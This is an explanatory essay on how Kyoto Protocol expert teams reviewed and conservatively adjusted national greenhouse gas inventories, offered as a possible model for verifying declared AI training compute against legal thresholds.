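# Expert review and conservative adjustment of greenhouse gas inventories as a model for declarations of AI training compute

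## Two quantities that are declared but not directly measured

A greenhouse gas inventory is a state's yearly estimate of its greenhouse gas emissions and removals, broken down by categories such as power stations, cattle, landfills and forests. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, these estimates determined whether an industrialised state had kept within its legal limit. International expert teams reviewed the estimates and could replace any they found deficient with their own figure, called an adjustment, which deliberately erred against the state.

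Governments now have a similar accounting problem with artificial intelligence. Several laws impose duties based on an AI model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and some proposals for an international agreement would limit that number. As with emissions, the regulated party calculates the figure and reports it to the authority. Kyoto's review procedure has been used in real cases, but no AI treaty with a similar review is in force, and applying the procedure to training compute is so far only an idea.

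### How the figures come about

Nobody meters a country's emissions. The British energy department explains in DESNZ's *2024 UK Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Final Figures* (2026) that measuring every exhaust, chimney and acre of land is impractical, so its statisticians use models. Most of the models come down to one multiplication:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are the amount of some activity, such as kilometres driven or tonnes of fuel burned. The emission factor is the emissions per unit of that activity. If one type of car covers 10 billion kilometres in a year and emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, the estimate is 1.5 million tonnes. Researchers typically measure only some representative sources, and the statisticians apply the resulting factor to all similar ones. Some sources need a fuller model. Waste in a landfill gives off methane for years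 after it is buried, and operators capture part of the gas, so a single multiplication would leave out most of what determines the emissions.

The GHG Institute's inventory lesson *Uncertainty* distinguishes direct measurement from estimation using proxy data, namely activity data and emission factors. Direct measurement is subject to uncertainty about the instrument and the sampling. With proxy data, it is also uncertain whether the activity is related to the emissions in the way assumed.

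The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts, such as 1.5 × 2.25. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit of a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a US law journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

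There are two common ways to calculate the total. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chip's theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data and for one another. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

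The other way starts from the model and its data. A language model has parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training procedure works out the correction. Hence the rule of thumb:

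training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens also takes an estimated 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The example was chosen so that the two numbers agree. In practice, a gap between them would be a reason to ask questions.

The calculation closely resembles an emissions inventory, with chip-hours as the activity data and the operations a chip actually performs in an hour as the emission factor. The hourly figure is the less certain of the two. With the same chips running for the same 90 days, the total in the example falls to 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations if utilisation was 35 per cent and rises to 3.5 × 10²⁵ if it was 45 per cent.

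Unlike a state, which has no way of finding out its true emissions, a developer can calculate its training compute almost exactly once it is clear what to count. The developer has the code, and software can count the operations in a training run from the sizes of the matrices that the run multiplies. Mostly only outsiders and developers with poor records need to estimate the figure.

It is unclear, though, what to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model learns from broad data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act covers more than these estimates do. Someone must specify which operations to include before compute can be objective and quantifiable, qualities the same article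 lists among its attractions as a target for regulation.

### Error, bias and caution

An estimate can contain both random error and bias. Random error varies in both directions, so taking more readings averages it out. For example, a power sensor on a rack of chips may read slightly high one minute and slightly low the next. Bias shifts every reading in the same direction. A fuel meter that always reads 3 per cent low gives an annual total that is 3 per cent low, however many readings the operator takes. The glossary in the Danish EPA's *Reducing Uncertainty in LCI* uses "uncertainty" as the general word for both. ISRIC, a soil research institute, defines them using the probability distribution of an estimate's possible errors. The mean of that distribution is the bias, and its standard deviation measures the random error.

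Estimates of British landfill emissions are a real example of what looks like bias. No data exist on waste sent to landfill before 1997, so statisticians used to work backwards from the 1997 figure using household and employment statistics. An external review found this inconsistent with the international guidelines, and in the 2026 release DESNZ switched to economic output as the proxy. This lowered the estimate of landfill emissions in 1990 by 17 million tonnes. If the new method is better, every earlier release overestimated those emissions by about that much, and averaging across releases would not have revealed the error.

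An uncertainty range is an interval around an estimate and the probability that the true value lies inside it. Gaia Company, a private firm that summarises the British statistics, gives the official uncertainty of the 2024 emissions total as 2.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. On a total of 373 million tonnes, that is roughly 10 million tonnes either way. For training compute, a declared 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with an uncertainty of 10 per cent gives a range from 8.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵.

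Such ranges deserve some suspicion, because they cover only the errors that statisticians know about and can quantify. DESNZ warns that changes of method are harder to quantify. Changes of method and data in the 2026 release together lowered the British total for 1990 by 2.5 per cent, from 810.7 to 790.8 million tonnes. The official range allows about the same percentage on either side of the 2024 figure. Some outside evidence supports the ranges. The department also infers emissions of gases other than carbon dioxide from their concentrations in the air, and for 2012 onwards these results fit within the uncertainty ranges.

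The last term, "conservative", describes a figure that errs in the direction unfavourable to the state or company that made the declaration. If a developer can show only that utilisation lay between 35 and 45 per cent, the conservative choice under an upper limit on compute is 45, although this is probably not the most accurate figure.

### The Kyoto rules and their dates

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change dates from May 1992. Its Annex I lists the mostly industrialised states that have the heavier duties, known as the Annex I Parties. The Convention's members adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, according to the International Trade Centre's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

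Two articles of the *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC, 1997) matter most here. Article 5, paragraph 2, requires states to estimate emissions using methods accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and provides for "appropriate adjustments" where a state does not use them. Article 8 sets up the expert review teams, which the convention's secretariat coordinates. Governments, and sometimes intergovernmental organisations, nominate the experts.

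That left nearly all the detail open, such as how to calculate an adjustment or what happens when the state objects. Negotiators settled much of it in UNFCCC's *2001 Marrakesh Accords amending (Kyoto Protocol)* (2001). The Protocol's members could adopt the rules only once the treaty was in force, and they did so at their first meeting, in Montreal in late 2005. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006) contains the decisions on adjustments (20/CMP.1), expert review (22/CMP.1) and compliance (27/CMP.1). The adjustment decision requires figures that are conservative for the state concerned and refers disagreements between a state and a review team to a Compliance Committee.

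The limits applied over two commitment periods, 2008 to 2012 and 2013 to 2020. The Paris Agreement of 2015 then became the main climate treaty. Under it, states choose their own targets, and experts still review the inventories but cannot adjust them.

### Base year, assigned amount and trading

The Kyoto Protocol limited each Annex I Party's emissions to a set percentage of its emissions in a base year. The base year was normally 1990, though some formerly communist states could use another year and any Annex I Party could choose 1995 for the fluorinated gases. A Party's assigned amount, the total it could emit over the first commitment period (2008 to 2012), was five times that percentage of its base-year emissions. A state with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a limit of 92 percent could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years.

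The arithmetic gives a state an incentive to overestimate its base-year emissions. If the state in the example overstates its base year by 2 million tonnes, it gains 9.2 million tonnes of allowance. Decision 20/CMP.1 therefore requires adjustments to guard against overestimates in the base year and underestimates in the commitment period. Once the assigned amount was fixed, no revised estimate could replace a base-year adjustment. For the years 2008 to 2012, a state could still submit a better estimate until it submitted its inventory for 2012.

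States could trade parts of their assigned amounts. If the state in the example emitted 470 million tonnes, it could comply by buying 10 million tonnes of allowance from a state with some to spare, and that amount moved from the seller's assigned amount to the buyer's. Buyers could also add credits from emission-saving projects in developing countries. A state that ended the period below its assigned amount could ask to carry the difference forward.

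Emissions trading gave states a reason to care about the quality of each other's inventories. A government that understated its emissions by 5 million tonnes would seem to have 5 million tonnes of allowances to sell, and the buyer would then use them to emit that amount. The treaty's drafters saw this connection, and Article 6 barred a state in breach of its estimation and reporting duties from acquiring credits from joint projects with other industrialised states.

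### Compute thresholds in law

AI law sets thresholds rather than anything like an assigned amount. Crossing a threshold is not a violation, but it brings duties such as reporting and safety evaluation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The first threshold was in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. A short table can cover the main examples since then.

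| Instrument | Threshold in operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶, with a cost test | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Law since 2024; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Signed in September 2025, with effect from January 2026 |
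| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 |

The two state laws are less settled than the European one, because a federal executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

All of these laws rely on the developer to calculate or estimate its model's training compute and conclude whether the total is above the threshold. A sloppy estimate does little harm when the total is far from the threshold. A model declared at 10²³ FLOP, for example, is under the European threshold even if the figure is wrong by a factor of ten. Errors matter more for a declaration like the 9.5 × 10²⁴ above, because its range includes the threshold and the choice of one utilisation figure determines whether the duties apply. A treaty limit on training compute would make such errors more serious, because states would be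 declaring the figures and their rivals would be reading them. No such limit is in force. Kyoto's members did have binding limits, and their inventories had errors large enough to matter, so they had to settle who decides which number counts when a declared figure is doubtful and close to a limit. AI law has hardly begun to address that question.

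## The IPCC's tiers, key categories and uncertainty rules

Reviewers need a rule for how a state should make an emission estimate before they can call one deficient. Kyoto's negotiators took that rule from the IPCC. Its 2006 Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories have five volumes, one of general guidance and one each for energy, industry, land use and waste. A 2019 Refinement updates parts of them without replacing them. States used the 1996 edition, with later guidance on good practice, for Kyoto's first commitment period and the 2006 edition for the second. The main ideas changed little between editions.

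Under the IPCC guidelines, an inventory should give a best estimate. A good inventory neither overstates nor understates emissions, as far as anyone can judge, and its compilers have reduced the uncertainty as far as is practicable. An estimate that errs high is therefore as faulty as one that errs low. Deliberately conservative estimates, which err against the reporting state, were introduced only with the adjustments under the Kyoto Protocol.

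No government has the resources to estimate every category well, so the guidelines set out methods of increasing detail, called tiers, and a test for identifying which categories should get the more detailed ones.

### Three tiers for cement

Cement kilns heat limestone, which is mostly calcium carbonate, until it breaks down into lime and carbon dioxide. The lime reacts with other minerals to form clinker, hard lumps that the plant grinds with a little gypsum to make cement. Inventory compilers count the carbon dioxide from burning the kiln's fuel separately, in the energy sector.

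Tier 1 needs only national statistics and a default emission factor. In the 2006 edition, the compiler multiplies the tonnes of cement produced by the share of clinker in it, corrects for clinker imports and exports, and multiplies the result by the default factor, which is 0.52 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker in UNFCCC training material (2022). Suppose a country makes 4 million tonnes of cement, 75 per cent of it clinker, and imports 0.2 million tonnes of that clinker. Its own kilns made 2.8 million tonnes, so the estimate is 1.46 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gas comes from the kiln, so without the trade correction a country that grinds imported clinker would report another country's emissions.

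Most of the default factor comes from simple chemistry. In *CO2 Emissions from Cement Production*, a background paper for the IPCC's earlier guidance, Gibbs, Soyka and Conneely multiply a default lime share of 64.6 per cent by 0.785, the weight of carbon dioxide released per unit of lime, to get 0.507. The 2006 figure is slightly higher because it includes an allowance for dust that leaves the kiln and never becomes clinker.

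For tier 2, the compiler collects clinker output from the plants and uses their measured lime share. If the plants in the example report 2.9 million tonnes of clinker with 66 per cent lime, and the compiler adds 2 per cent for dust, the estimate rises to 1.53 million tonnes.

Tier 3 starts with the raw materials that go into the kiln. Plants weigh every carbonate, analyse its composition and work out what fraction broke down. With 3.5 million tonnes of calcium carbonate, of which 99 per cent breaks down, the estimate is 1.52 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Cement Sustainability Initiative (2011), an industry programme, called this method impractical because plants use many raw materials and would have to monitor their chemistry continuously. The industry had an obvious interest in a cheaper method, but its objection had merit. Gibbs and colleagues expected measured lime shares to differ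 little from the default, but estimated that carbon dioxide from lost dust equals 2 to 6 per cent of the clinker figure. Measuring clinker and dust well therefore probably improves a cement estimate more than analysing the chemistry in finer detail.

Livestock methane is harder to estimate. Under tier 1, the compiler multiplies the number of animals of each species by a default factor. Under tier 2, according to the GHG Institute's *Highlights from IPCC Good Practice Guidance*, the compiler has to divide the herd by age, sex and performance and estimate what a typical animal in each group eats. CCAFS, an agricultural research programme, lists some of the data needed: daily milk production, milk fat content, feed digestibility and the percentage of females that give birth in a year. Tier 3 uses detailed models of digestion or direct measurements.

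The choice of tier can bias the livestock estimate in a predictable direction. A cow that gives more milk eats more and emits more methane. If farmers replace a large herd with a smaller one of more productive cows, tier 1 shows emissions falling in proportion to the number of animals, when they actually fall by less. A state with a binding limit would have little reason to correct this error.

### Finding the key categories

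The guidelines therefore limit the state's choice of tier. *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (Goodwin, Paciornik and colleagues, 2019), a chapter of the 2019 Refinement, defines key categories as those that significantly influence the inventory's level, trend or uncertainty. The basic test, Approach 1, uses only the emission estimates.

The level assessment measures each category's share of the total:

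level share = |category estimate| ÷ sum of all |category estimates|

The vertical bars mean the compiler ignores minus signs. Forests usually take up more carbon dioxide than they release, so they enter the inventory as negative numbers, and without the bars they would cancel out other categories. Finland's forests took up 35.8 million tonnes in 2016. That made them the largest entry in the country's assessment, at 32 per cent of the total, although Finland's net emissions were only 31.7 million tonnes.

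The compiler then sorts the categories from largest to smallest and adds up the shares until they reach 95 per cent. Every category needed to get there is key. An invented country with five categories shows how this works, with emissions in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

| Category | Base year | Latest year | Level share | Share of all change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 80 | 50 | 50% | 73.2% |
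| Road transport | 25 | 31 | 31% | 14.6% |
| Cattle | 16 | 15 | 15% | 2.4% |
| Refrigerant gases | 0 | 3 | 3% | 7.3% |
| Cement | 2 | 1 | 1% | 2.4% |
| Total | 123 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

Power stations and road transport together make up 81 per cent of emissions in the latest year, and cattle bring the total to 96 per cent, so these three categories are key by level. The compiler repeats the calculation for the base year, and here the same three are key.

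The trend assessment looks for categories that are small but changing fast:

trend score = |change in the category| ÷ |change in the national total|

For power stations this is 30 ÷ 23, or 1.30. The compiler divides each score by the sum of all the scores, which is 1.78 here, to get the percentages in the last column. The three largest, for power stations, road transport and refrigerant gases, add up to 95.1 per cent, so these categories are key by trend. Refrigerant gases are only 3 per cent of emissions, but they are key because they have grown from nothing. The 2006 edition used a different formula, which measured how far a category's trend departed from the national one, so a category that fell at the same rate as the national total scored zero.

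Four of the five categories are now key, all except cement. For cement, the compiler may use any tier that suits the available data, including tier 1. For the other four, the compiler must follow each category's decision tree, which usually leads to tier 2 or 3. For livestock methane, the GHG Institute explains that tier 2 applies to the significant species, those that produce at least 25 to 30 per cent of the category's emissions.

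As an exception to the rule, a state may use tier 1 for a key category if the data for a higher tier do not exist and collecting them would seriously drain resources from other key categories. The state must document the reason and give the category top priority for improvement. A reviewer who finds tier 1 in a key category therefore has reason to ask about it, but the finding does not by itself prove a fault.

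Some categories move back and forth across the 95 per cent line, so Goodwin and colleagues suggest checking those between 95 and 97 per cent against at least three earlier years. They also warn against splitting a category into many small pieces that share one method, because the pieces may drop off the list of key categories. The calculation misses any source that the state has left out, so compilers are supposed to use their judgement to add such categories, along with any that they expect to grow.

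A more demanding version of the test, Approach 2, multiplies each estimate by its uncertainty before ranking and stops at 90 per cent. For Finland, Approach 1 identifies 31 categories by level and Approach 2 identifies 16. Coal and other solid fuels burned in the energy industries are the second-largest entry under Approach 1 but are not on the Approach 2 list, because the uncertainty of those emissions is low. Nitrous oxide from wastewater is less than 0.1 per cent of the total but is on the Approach 2 list because its uncertainty is 419 per cent.

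### Adding up the uncertainties

Approach 2 requires an uncertainty estimate for every category. The IPCC asks for a 95 per cent confidence interval where there are enough data and accepts the judgement of national experts where there are not. Past corrections to the data can sometimes help with the estimate. In *Uncertainty analysis in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, a course from the climate convention's secretariat, Ezcurra (2025) gives the example of a ministry that revised one year's diesel sales by 4.5 per cent and another year's petrol sales by 3.7 per cent, and infers an uncertainty of about 5 per cent for the fuel statistics.

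Two formulas then combine the inputs. Together they make up the error propagation method. When the compiler multiplies quantities, as with activity data and an emission factor, the percentage uncertainties combine as follows:

U = √(U₁² + U₂² + …)

When the compiler adds quantities, each uncertainty first has to be in tonnes:

U = √((U₁ × E₁)² + (U₂ × E₂)² + …) ÷ |E₁ + E₂ + …|

Here E is the estimate for a category and U its percentage uncertainty. In the invented country, the calculation might look like this:

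| Category | Emissions (million tonnes) | Activity data | Emission factor | Combined | In million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 50 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Road transport | 31 | 4% | 3% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Cattle | 15 | 5% | 30% | 30% | 4.6 |
| Refrigerant gases | 3 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Cement | 1 | 6% | 8% | 10% | 0.1 |

The national uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the last column, which is 5.6 million tonnes, or 5.6 per cent of the total. This is much smaller than the column's plain sum of 10.2 million tonnes because independent errors partly cancel out. Cattle produce 15 per cent of the emissions but account for about two-thirds of the sum of squares. Better data on cattle feed would therefore reduce the national uncertainty much more than better data on power stations, which would hardly change it.

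The formula for sums assumes that errors are independent, and it understates the uncertainty when they move together. Suppose the compiler splits the cattle into ten regions of equal size and uses the same default emission factor, with its 30 per cent uncertainty, for each. The formula now gives 9.5 per cent for cattle as a whole, although the split has added no information about their emissions. If the factor is too low, it is too low in all ten regions, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out and the correct uncertainty is still 30 per cent. In the extreme case where all errors in the table move together, the national uncertainty is 10.2 per cent, not 5.6 per cent.

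Correlation can also reduce uncertainty. Ezcurra gives the example of fuel emissions calculated as tonnes of fuel × energy per tonne × carbon dioxide per unit of energy. Laboratories often derive the last factor by dividing the fuel's carbon content by its energy content. If they overestimate the energy content, the second factor is too high and the third is too low. These errors cancel in the product, so treating the two factors as independent overstates the uncertainty.

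Error propagation also assumes that errors are fairly small and symmetric. When these conditions fail, the guidelines offer Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative. The compiler gives every input a probability distribution, and a computer draws a random value from each, calculates the emissions and repeats this thousands of times. The uncertainty range is the middle 95 per cent of the results. The GHG Institute points out that the method works with distributions of any shape. It also works with correlated inputs if the compiler specifies the correlation.

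Nitrous oxide from fertiliser that washes off fields shows the difference. The estimate depends on the share of nitrogen that leaches away and the share of the leached nitrogen that turns into nitrous oxide. In this example, each share could be anywhere from half to double its central value and follows a lognormal distribution, which is lopsided with a long upper tail. If the central estimate is 1 million tonnes, the simulation gives a range of 0.38 to 2.67 million. Applying the formula for products to the lower and upper halves separately gives 0.29 to 2.41 million, which is too low at both ends.

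Neither method detects simple mistakes. In one of Ezcurra's exercises, a grid operator's annual figures imply that its gas turbines turned 42 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, which is believable, but the monthly figures imply 363 per cent for July. Someone had dropped a digit from July's gas consumption, and correcting it raises the year's total by 20 per cent. An uncertainty range calculated from the annual figures would not have revealed the error, which a person had to find by comparing the two sets of figures.

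### One number against the limit

The test of whether a state had met its Kyoto target did not use any of these ranges. A state with an assigned amount of 460 million tonnes complied if it declared 459 million and had to buy allowances if it declared 461 million, whether the uncertainty was 2 per cent or 20. If errors are symmetric and unbiased, a state that declares exactly its limit has an even chance of having exceeded it.

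The uncertainty of national totals was large relative to the Kyoto targets. The inventory specialist Tinus Pulles puts it at roughly 3 to 8 per cent, and the average target was about 5 per cent below the base year. Early estimates were higher. *The Political and Economic Costs of a Fully Verifiable Kyoto Protocol* (Obersteiner, Jonas and Nilsson, 2000) cites 18.5 per cent for Britain and 21 per cent for Norway in 1990, and concludes that most states would be unable to prove that their emissions in 2010 differed from those in 1990.

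The change between two years is easier to establish than the level in either, again because of correlation. Suppose a state reports a cut from 100 to 95 million tonnes, with an uncertainty of 5 per cent in each year. If the errors are independent, the cut is 5 million tonnes give or take 6.9 million, so emissions may not have fallen. If the same faulty emission factors affect both years and the correlation between the errors is 0.9, the margin falls to 2.2 million and the cut is fairly certain. The uncertainty in British figures was likewise smaller for the trend (4 per cent) than for the level (18.5 per cent). This is the best technical defence of the Kyoto test, which compared emissions with a limit derived from the state's own base year. The defence holds only if the state applies the same methods throughout.

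Obersteiner and colleagues wanted the treaty to require states to prove the trend in their emissions. A state would have to cut emissions by enough beyond its target to show, with a chosen level of confidence, that it had met the target. In their example, a state with a target of a 5 per cent cut must report a 7 per cent cut to be 95 per cent confident of having met it. They estimated that this rule would raise the cost of compliance at least fivefold unless states reduced their uncertainties. The cost would fall back to about the original level if states could count everything their forests absorbed, but this would conflict with the plan's aim of improving certainty, because forests are among the least certain entries in an inventory.

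In a companion paper, *Avoiding a Lemons Market by Including Uncertainty in the Kyoto Protocol* (2000), Obersteiner, Ermoliev and colleagues made an economic case based on George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad refuse to pay for quality and sellers stop offering it. They argued that if nobody can check emission claims, states will exaggerate and the carbon market will collapse. Under their proposed clause, a state could cut emissions, reduce its uncertainty or buy verified certificates, whichever was cheapest.

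The analogy is flawed, as the paper partly concedes, because the buyer of a bad car has to drive it, while the buyer of a doubtful allowance can use it for compliance like any other. *Practical Policy Applications of Uncertainty Analysis for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Gillenwater, Sussman and Cohen, 2007) explains that an allowance is worth one tonne if the trading rules define it that way, however uncertain the seller's inventory is. The loss falls on the climate and on states that reported honestly, so the market alone will not ensure that the data are reliable.

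Gillenwater and colleagues also worked out what a correction for uncertainty would look like. A regulator picks a level of confidence and a tolerated excess, and raises the declared figure until the true emissions are unlikely to exceed it by more than that. For normally distributed errors their results follow from this formula:

adjusted figure = declared figure × (1 + z × U ÷ 1.96) ÷ (1 + tolerated excess)

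The value of z is 1.28 for 90 per cent confidence and 1.64 for 95 per cent. If the uncertainty is 50 per cent and the regulator requires 90 per cent confidence and tolerates an excess of 10 per cent, it adds about 20 per cent. For the invented country, whose uncertainty is 5.6 per cent, a regulator that requires 95 per cent confidence and tolerates no excess adds 4.7 per cent. Across Pulles's range, it would add 2.5 to 6.7 per cent. Such a correction could have doubled the effort that an average Kyoto target required.

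The additions are usually far smaller if the regulator wants confidence in the size of the cut rather than in the level of emissions. For a 7 per cent cut that is itself 50 per cent uncertain, the regulator adds only 3 per cent to be 90 per cent confident that the state achieved at least nine-tenths of it. When countries trade emission cuts, a tonne saved where data are poor can be worth more than a tonne saved elsewhere, because cutting uncertain emissions also removes some of the uncertainty. Suppose two countries each emit 100 tonnes, with uncertainties of 40 and 50 per cent, and the regulator wants trade to leave the upper bound of their combined emissions unchanged. A tonne saved in the second country is then worth 1.11 tonnes saved in the first.

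Gillenwater and colleagues did this arithmetic but advised against using national uncertainty estimates for compliance, mainly because the estimates depend too much on opinion. They cite a finding that countries' uncertainty figures for nitrous oxide differed by a factor of about a hundred, largely because expert judgements differed. American experts once put the uncertainty of methane from manure at 15 per cent, but improvements in method and data the next year changed the estimate by 60 per cent. A correction based on such figures would also reward states for investigating their errors less thoroughly. A state that investigated carefully and reported 8 per cent uncertainty would face a larger correction than one that looked less closely and reported 3 per cent.

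This is probably the strongest reason for negotiators to prefer a point estimate, but they had others. They had fought over targets so small that one more percentage point could have serious political consequences. If uncertainty had counted in the accounts, states with a lot of farming and little heavy industry would have been at the greatest disadvantage, since agricultural emissions are hard to estimate. Traders would have had to wait for agreed uncertainties before knowing how much a state had to sell. Under the Kyoto Protocol, uncertainty affected the accounts only where a review team replaced a deficient estimate. The team then used standard factors from a published table, so a state could not gain by reporting a narrow range.

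The choice made the method of estimation legally important. A state near its limit could raise or lower its reported emissions by several per cent through its choice of tier, emission factors or treatment of missing data, and the compliance test used only the total. The only protection against a total skewed in the state's favour was for people to check, category by category, how the state had arrived at it.

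## How expert teams reviewed a national inventory

The convention's secretariat began organising such checks as a trial in 2000, and from 2003 every Annex I Party had to accept a yearly technical review. The United States went through it too, although it never took on a Kyoto limit. For states with a limit, the review teams did the same work but could also adjust a figure that the state failed to correct.

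### From April to the following spring

Sweden's 2013 inventory is a convenient example. Its dates are in UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2013), and UNFCCC's *Handbook for the Review of National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, a draft guide for reviewers from a few years later, describes the review steps.

Sweden submitted the inventory on 12 April, three days before the deadline. It covered 1990 to 2011, and ended there because states get about fifteen months after the end of a year to compile that year's figures. It consisted of a set of standard tables and a written report explaining the data and methods. The 2010 format of the tables had nearly 150,000 items, according to *Climate Change* (2010) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

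Secretariat staff began with an initial check of whether the submission was complete and in the right format, and published a status report on it by 5 June. They then carried out the synthesis and assessment, comparing all 44 submissions with one another and with earlier years. A useful figure at this stage is the implied emission factor, which is the reported emissions divided by the reported activity data. If a state reports 7.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from household solid fuels with an energy content of 100,000 terajoules, its implied factor is 74 tonnes per terajoule. The secretariat published the comparison on 24 June but shared a second part, on possible problems in each inventory, only with the state concerned and its reviewers. It later merged the initial check and the synthesis into one initial assessment.

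About four weeks before the review week, the experts receive the inventory, two earlier submissions and the previous review reports. Two weeks later they send the state their questions. The handbook gives examples of good and bad questions. In one example, a state's implied factor for household solid fuels was between 72.2 and 75.3 tonnes per terajoule, lower than other states' figures. The state's officials cannot be expected to know why their factor is lower than everyone else's, so it is better to ask which fuels the category includes, which factor the state used for each and where it got those factors. The answers let the expert work out whether the low figure is an error or households there burn an unusual mix of fuels.

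The team reviewing Sweden's inventory did its main work in the country, from Monday 2 to Saturday 7 September. On such a visit, the experts spend most of the week talking to the people who compiled the inventory and can go through the calculation files with them. The team usually meets every day to compare notes, and on Friday each expert presents their findings to the state.

On Saturday the team agrees on what is still unresolved. If the state has a Kyoto limit, the team must decide which of the issues it found are "problems", meaning failures of transparency, accuracy, consistency, comparability or completeness. Any unresolved problem that could affect whether the state meets its commitments goes on a list called the "Saturday paper", with advice on how to solve it. The state has six weeks to respond. If Sweden had received such a list on 7 September, it would have had until 19 October.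 If the response does not resolve the problems, the team starts calculating an adjustment, which has its own deadlines.

Meanwhile, the experts draft their report. Secretariat staff check and edit it, the state gets four weeks to comment, and the team has to explain in writing how it handled each comment. Only the final report becomes public, so outsiders can read the team's conclusions but not the questions and answers that led to them.

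The secretariat expected to publish the Swedish report in February or March 2014. Of the 43 reports from the previous year's reviews, 41 came out after the due date, the slowest by 28 weeks. Only six were out by 20 March 2013, so most states were finishing their next inventory, due in April, without a final report on the last one. The experts who lead the teams then agreed to give more states their provisional findings at the end of the review week.

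### Desk, centralised and in-country reviews

Sweden had an in-country review, the most thorough of three formats.

| | Desk | Centralised | In-country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the experts work | In their own offices | Together, usually in Bonn | In the state under review |
| States per review | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Experts per sector | 1 or 2, all experienced | 2 or 3 | 1, usually experienced |
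| Contact with the state | Online and by phone | Online and by phone | Mostly in person |

In 2013 the secretariat organised 11 in-country reviews, eight centralised reviews that covered 32 states, and one desk review, of Malta. A visiting team can examine much better than a centralised team in Bonn the national arrangements behind an inventory, such as which agency supplies which data and who checks them. In a centralised review, the experts divide up the work, so if there are four inventories and two agriculture specialists, each specialist might take the lead on two. New reviewers often start with centralised reviews because experienced colleagues are in the same building. Time is short, and in 2013 the lead reviewers told centralised teams to pay special attention to earlier recommendations and to large recalculations.

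### Checking against the rules

In all three formats, reviewers compare the inventory with the agreed rules. They check whether the state used a method the IPCC guidelines allow for the category, whether the data and emission factors are suitable and documented, whether any source is missing, and whether the methods are consistent from year to year. They do not measure emissions. Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, distinguishes this kind of validation from verification against independent measurements.

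An inventory can pass review even if its total is very uncertain. Russia reported an uncertainty of about 40 per cent for its 2007 emissions, or 800 million tonnes, slightly more than Canada emitted that year. GAO found that reviewers still considered the Russian inventory generally of high quality, because they judged it by its consistency with the guidelines.

Germany had the opposite experience. In its 2009 inventory it adopted newer guidance and emission factors for agriculture, which lowered its estimate for 2006 by about 1.2 per cent of the national total. Germany did not give the justification that the rules require for such a change, and the review team objected. The next year Germany returned to its old methods and the estimate went back up. The newer methods may have been more accurate, but the review did not settle whether they were.

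Still, checking an inventory against the rules can reveal real errors. Reviewers of the 2009 US inventory noticed that its figures for the carbon content of coal came from data collected between 1973 and 1989. They also noticed that a value used for livestock manure came from a 1996 handbook, although dairy cows had become much more productive since then. GAO calculated that the outdated manure value led to an underestimate of about 4.7 per cent of US nitrous oxide emissions, or 0.2 per cent of all US greenhouse gas emissions. Reviewers of Russia's inventory found that it left out carbon dioxide from organic forest soils, which they thought could be significant.

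Experts whom GAO interviewed saw the lack of independent verification as a limitation and blamed it on a shortage of independent statistics. Reviewers do have some outside figures. According to UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2021), lead reviewers encouraged teams to use fuel data from the International Energy Agency and wanted farm data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization added as a standard source. But both organisations get much of their data from governments, so a government that falsified its fuel statistics consistently and at the source would probably pass review.

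### Who the reviewers are

Governments nominate most of the reviewers on the secretariat's roster, and intergovernmental organisations can nominate others. Every team needs specialists in energy, industrial processes, agriculture, land use and waste, and at least one generalist for matters that affect the whole inventory, such as the uncertainty analysis. Two members also serve as lead reviewers, one from an Annex I Party and one from a state outside Annex I, usually a developing country. They coordinate the work, check the questions before the state under review receives them, and try to keep the team's judgements consistent with those of other teams.

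The secretariat tries to balance the teams as a whole in the same way. In 2021 the reviewers were 119 people from 55 states, 68 of them from Annex I Parties and 51 from other countries. A state with an emission limit thus has its figures checked by people from both its competitors in the carbon market and countries without limits, which presumably makes the result harder to dismiss as partisan. Experts from developing countries can also use what they learn to improve their own countries' inventories.

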